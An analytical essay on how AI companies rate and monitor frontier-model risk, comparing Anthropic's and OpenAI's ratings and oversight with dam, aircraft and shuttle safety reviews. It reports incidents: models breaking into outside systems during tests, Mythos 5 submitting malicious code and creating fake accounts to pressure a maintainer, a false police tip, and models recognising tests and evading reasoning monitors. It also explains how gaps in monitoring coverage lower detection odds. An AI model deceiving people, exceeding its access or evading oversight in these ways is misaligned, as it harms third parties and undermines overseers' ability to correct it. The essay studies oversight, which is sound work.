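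By November OpenAI had released a Critical model to the public. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), quotes the company's ratings: GPT-6.2 Astra is Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and the first model OpenAI has released that is High for self-improvement. OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet. Like a dam's hazard potential, the rating describes the harm a model could do and leaves out the condition of its protections, so a customer can't tell from "Critical" how dangerous the released product is.

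Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023. By December 2025, the company had already begun planning as though every new model might pose a High risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). That is a sensible default when tests are unreliable, because a mistaken result then can't remove the safeguards.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one needs a safety case before release. For the levels that concern AI research, the company also wants a safety case before it uses the model widely in-house.

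Anthropic publishes risk reports that end in verbal ratings such as "very low" or "low", but a worse rating would not necessarily stop its work. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, published on thezvi, reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the current version of Anthropic's scaling policy abandoned a unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary flexibility. A good rating can still be a reason to continue. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that when OpenAI paused, Anthropic pointed to its latest risk report and said that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held.

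The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" ones, including many systems for hiring, credit scoring and policing. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs and design for human oversight. Most other systems have only transparency duties or none. Article 6 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lets a provider decide that a listed system is not high-risk, for example because it does a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a human assessment. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system, but does not need approval beforehand.

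If a provider judges that its AI system is not high-risk, the system is exempt from a duty that directly concerns attention. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in 2026 the European Parliament and the Council both backed a delay to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

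Outsiders also grade the companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave no company better than a C+ in the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. There is little evidence that such grades change how companies behave. A company that publishes a new safety policy after a poor grade may be responding to the law instead. OpenAI (2026), for instance, presented its Frontier Governance Framework as an explanation of how its practices fit new requirements in California and the EU.

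### How Anthropic arrived at "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the models that existed on 15 July. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2". One section rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment. A model is misaligned, roughly, if its internal reasoning leads it towards conduct a well-informed person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. Anthropic lists eight pathways by which a misaligned model with access to an organisation's systems might cause harm, including corrupting safety research, planting a backdoor for a later model and copying itself to outside computers.

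A post on the forum LessWrong, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, sets out the argument step by step. For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic multiplies three things:

chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm if it does | Share of harm not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
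| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown, across many situations | Very low | Not stated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, only in particular situations | Low (chance and harm judged together) | See left | Low |

Most of these judgements depend on a claim that isn't in the table, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning abilities to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. If the claim is true, Anthropic can treat the absence of alarming behaviour as evidence that the models are safe.

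Let *m* be the chance that serious hidden misalignment exists, and *d* the chance that monitoring would have exposed it by now. After a clean record, the remaining chance is

*m*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *md*)

This is the formula that Fanshawe used for a radiologist who has searched part of an X-ray, with *d* in place of the share searched. If *m* is 10% and *d* is 0.9, a clean record lowers the chance to 1.1%. If *d* is 0.3, the record lowers it only to 7.2%, and if the model can hide perfectly, it stays at 10%. Anthropic can't work out *d* from the clean record, so it relies on tests of how well models can reason without writing out their steps and how well they can disguise what they are doing.

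In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's claims together imply a "very low" risk, but that the company rated it "low" because of increased uncertainty. He agrees with the rating but disputes several of the claims. Anthropic had rated the risk "very low" in its February report and again in the spring for a newer model, though it said then that the risk was higher than before, so its ratings became more cautious over time.

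Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August rating for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than that safeguards or alignment training would have prevented one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions.

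Anthropic and METR reached the same rating for partly different reasons. Those reasons matter to anyone who relies on the rating, because a rating based on good safeguards holds only until they fail, while one based on a model's limited ability may not apply to the next model.

### What would reopen the rating?

The release of a more capable model should reopen the question, and Anthropic has released several since July. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the task horizon of AI models, meaning the length of software task they can complete half the time, doubles about every 3.6 months. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take. At that rate, the horizon would have grown by a factor of about two and a half between 15 July and early December. A longer horizon doesn't translate directly into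 an ability to evade monitoring or sabotage research, but it weakens the main reason METR relied on.

In August, Anthropic disclosed that filters against help with biological weapons had been off for 11 months on some platforms. Because of this failure, it retroactively raised its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk, though not above "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

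Incidents should also inform a risk rating. In July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. According to the LessWrong post, Anthropic hadn't reviewed the transcripts of that test when it published its rating. Anthropic later called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". This doesn't prove that the rating was wrong, since the institute found no resulting harm and the test ran without the usual cyber safeguards. But there should be a fixed procedure for reporting such evidence to the people who set the rating.

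Outside reviewers can also reopen a rating. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the February report hadn't adequately supported its rating of the risk from automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR also wants regular assessments of the whole company instead of a single assessment when a model comes out (METR, *June 2026 progress report*, 2026). In November, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised to publish the company's own account of where it stands against its scaling policy (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

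These are all reasons to reassess a rating, but in most cases somebody still has to choose to do so. A stronger arrangement would make each claim lapse when a specified event occurs. If a new model hides its reasoning much better in tests, for instance, the claim about covert capabilities would lapse, along with every rating that depends on it.

### Did low ratings weaken the monitoring?

In several incidents during 2025 and 2026, AI companies were slow to notice what was happening on their own systems. If low ratings make operators less watchful, the effect might appear in these incidents.

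| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons filters off on Anthropic's contractor platforms | May 2025 to April 2026 | April 2026 |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system during a test | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Three similar break-ins by Claude models | From April 2026 | July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip | July 2026 | Disclosed after about two months |

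On the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models, a setting meant only for Anthropic's own staff turned off the bioweapons filters for 11 months, along with the logging that would have revealed the problem. The Russian article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026) reports that about 50,000 contractors held 133 million conversations on the platforms in that period. Anthropic's February risk report did not cover the platforms as a source of risk. The gap was already nine months old by then, so the omission can't have caused it, but covering the platforms might have led Anthropic to close it two months sooner.

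The break-ins happened in cybersecurity tests that were all built by the same outside partner, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the real internet. Anthropic looked through about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it came across a set it had missed, which contained the fourth. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

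The models in these tests ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic normally uses to prevent misuse, as Anthropic said when it first disclosed the incidents. Cybersecurity tests usually run that way so that testers can see what a model can do. The low rating for misalignment doesn't seem to have been the reason these safeguards were absent.

Haiku 4.5 may be an example of a lower risk rating reducing operators' attention. Anthropic released this small model in October 2025 under level 2 of its safety standards, a less strict level than it used for its larger models. In July 2026 the model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Anthropic disclosed the case that October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police called the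 two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

However, the public record doesn't show that Haiku's lower level contributed to the delay. The levels concerned misuse and the theft of models, not how closely staff read test transcripts. Anthropic also took about seven months to discover what Opus 4.6 had done, although it released that model under the stricter level 3. If the rating had determined how much attention staff paid, they should have discovered the higher-rated model's actions sooner.

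OpenAI's record doesn't establish a link either. In July, limited internal use of a long-running model exposed kinds of failure that tests before deployment had missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company paused access and used the failures to build new tests. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said it now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

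The new reviews suggest the trouble was that a research model available only inside the laboratory had fewer formal checks to pass. OpenAI applies its Frontier Governance Framework to models it has released, but only "in some cases" to those it uses internally. Calvin similarly complained that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal use.

Informal labels may therefore have mattered more than the ratings. "Internal use", "simulation" and "research model" each implied that a mistake would stay inside the company, much as the label "routine maintenance" kept the repairs at Oroville away from regulators. This is an inference from the incidents, and no company has described its errors this way. But it would explain why highly rated models got no more attention than Haiku did.

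### People who check what AI has labelled harmless

The most direct evidence would come from an experiment in which people supervise an AI agent and see some of its actions, chosen at random, labelled "low-risk". Nobody appears to have published one. Dratsch and colleagues' study of radiologists was similar, but its wrong suggestions could overstate the risk as well as understate it.

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) describes an experiment in which some people saw how confident a model was in each prediction. They relied on the model more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, as they should have. Their final decisions were no more accurate, partly because people need information the model lacks to correct it. A label can therefore help people judge when to trust a model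 without making their decisions more accurate.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of its coding agent let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble, rather than simply becoming complacent after a run of uneventful sessions. This could make their oversight better or worse, depending on what they notice.

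At the scale of a whole company, an AI system usually determines what people look at. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read all of the 133 million contractor conversations. It flagged 1,197 as suspicious, more than half of them from Anthropic's own teams, and 62 got a close reading. Nobody found clear malicious use. Even if people did all the close reading, they examined about one conversation in every 2 million. In the Swedish breast cancer trial, by contrast, a radiologist still looked at every image that the software rated low risk.

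Random checks alone can't easily show how many harmful conversations were missed. To be 95% confident that Sonnet 5 had missed fewer than 100, reviewers would have to read about 4 million unflagged conversations and find none that were harmful. A more practical test is to add invented harmful transcripts to the normal stream, as airports do with fake weapons, and count how many the AI monitor and the human reviewers catch.

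The missing experiment would be easy to run with the same method. Reviewers would read identical transcripts of an agent's work, some containing sabotage, with either no label or a "low-risk" label, assigned at random. If reviewers missed more sabotage in the labelled transcripts, without a matching fall in false alarms, the label would be making them worse at detecting sabotage, not just less willing to flag it.

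### A threshold missed by 0.03

The risk category used to rule out a spillway failure at Oroville didn't record how much damage a failure could still do. Anthropic's August report contains a comparable yes-or-no judgement about one of the company's thresholds, which concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI research. In the public version, Anthropic reported a marked speed-up from AI, but "not yet by a factor of 2".

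Anthropic was less certain in the version that METR saw. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this version's central estimate was a speed-up of just under two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still considered it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

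An estimate of 1.97 is so close to the threshold of 2 that it barely favours either answer. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR gave a range of about 1.3 to 3 for its later estimate of how much faster Anthropic's capabilities were improving. If the 1.97 estimate has a similar range, and the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is almost a one in two chance that the true value is above 2, which a reader could not tell from the answer "not yet".

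METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and thought the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" already seemed to have been crossed.

The comparison with Oroville is only partly unfavourable to Anthropic. The reviewers at the dam shared the mistaken belief about the rock, and the next review was about five years away. Anthropic gave METR the less flattering figures, and METR published its disagreement within three months. An early warning threshold is also set below the level of serious danger, so a small error there does much less harm than one at the last line of defence.

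Thresholds can also change. In the same report, Anthropic narrowed its biological weapons threshold from models that significantly help an attacker to those that can functionally substitute for scarce human expertise. Mowshowitz considers such substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries about leaving out other ways a model could help. A model that was above the old threshold could now be below the new one without having become any safer. If Anthropic published how much monitoring such models received before and after the change, outsiders could see whether the label affects vigilance when the model stays the same.

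### Counting on oversight

Boeing rated a failure "major" because it assumed pilots would cope with it. Anthropic similarly assumes that its oversight will limit the harm from misalignment. According to the LessWrong post, Anthropic reasons that a model trying to do harm would probably need many attempts, that many of these would happen where Anthropic is monitoring, and that Anthropic would detect at least one and then act.

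Whether the chain holds depends on how the attempts are spread. Take a model that makes ten attempts, with monitoring in half of all places and an even chance of detection wherever there is monitoring. If each attempt lands in a random place, the chance that Anthropic catches at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.5)<sup>10</sup> = 94%

But if all ten attempts happen in the same place, there is a 50% chance that nobody is monitoring it, so the total chance of detection falls to about 50% and more attempts barely raise it.

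The misconfigured tests resembled the second case because normal monitoring was off in all of them. Mowshowitz argues that a company that overlooked unintended internet access in some 141,000 test runs should be less sure that it would notice something worse. Anthropic could reply that the models in those runs weren't hiding anything, and that it found the break-ins once it searched for them. This suggests that it can investigate well, but the rating depends on somebody noticing a problem in time to act.

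The two companies' tests of oversight also share a weakness. Boeing never simulated the warnings that a failed sensor would cause, and Anthropic learned most about its monitoring from places it already monitored. Like the changes the FAA required to the 737 MAX, Anthropic's fix avoids depending on a quick human response. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches in real time for models that aggressively probe a test environment, try to escape it or unexpectedly obtain internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

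### An uneventful record

NASA came to treat foam strikes as acceptable after a long run of safe landings. AI developers and their reviewers also use uneventful experience as evidence of safety. In its review of Anthropic's early 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) said it would have been less confident in the "very low" rating without several weeks of public use free of major incidents.

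That is reasonable, within limits, because millions of people giving a model different tasks will expose many faults that testers missed. But that January, an early version of the same model had already broken into an outside system during a test without cyber safeguards, and nobody knew until August. The break-in doesn't contradict METR's statement, which was about public use, but it does show that a record can show no incidents because nobody has searched it.

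The parallel with NASA is otherwise weak. A quiet period didn't lead Anthropic to lower its risk rating for misalignment, and that rating got worse between February and August. NASA knew about the foam and grew used to it, whereas Anthropic didn't know about the break-ins. The closest AI equivalent would be a known fault that a company keeps tolerating because it has done no serious harm. Anthropic could come to tolerate the faults in its category of known misalignment in this way, since it rates their expected harm as low partly because the examples so far haven't been catastrophic.

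### Where the engineering comparison breaks down

Dams change slowly enough for a review every five or ten years to be useful, whereas Anthropic's two risk reports came out about six months apart. By the earlier formula, if reviews take place every six months and each catches 90% of errors, a wrong rating lasts about 3.7 months on average. At the current rate, the length of task that models can handle doubles in that time. If each review catches only 30% of errors, a wrong rating lasts 17 months on average, long enough for a 26-fold increase. Reviews of AI systems therefore have to be frequent and catch most errors, but METR's title describes the relevant abilities as "getting harder to measure".

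Developers also control much of the evidence about their own ratings. Boeing did too, but the FAA could legally demand it. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), outside evaluators get access to AI companies at the companies' discretion. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI speeds up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would help others go faster and increase the risk. That may well be right, but the redactions leave the public with a rating it can't examine. Anthropic has said that it will give six METR staff access similar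 to an employee's, which should help METR more than it helps anyone else.

Anthropic also asked Mythos 5, one of the models under assessment, to review the August report. Its review described the report as mostly candid but criticised one section as more reassuring than the full record allowed. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair. Such criticism is useful because anyone can check it against the record, but a model's approval is weak evidence, since a model that was hiding something would presumably also approve of a low rating.

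The greatest difference is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. A crack doesn't close up when an inspector arrives. If a model recognises a share *w* of its tests and behaves well in those, the rate of bad behaviour that testers observe is only

(1 − *w*) × true rate

When *w* is 0.9, the true rate is ten times the observed one, and running more tests of the same kind won't correct the error. Anthropic's report lists this among its limitations. OpenAI found more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes an Anthropic research post: "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it".

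AI developers have some advantages over dam engineers. Anthropic could go back through 481 million transcripts with a better question in mind, whereas an engineer can't repeat the 2014 review of Oroville with the dam as it was then. A developer can also rerun an old model under new conditions, or stop every copy of it at once. If a low rating meant that a developer didn't look closely enough at first, later checks can partly make up for it, provided the company has kept the transcripts and nothing irreversible has happened in the meantime.
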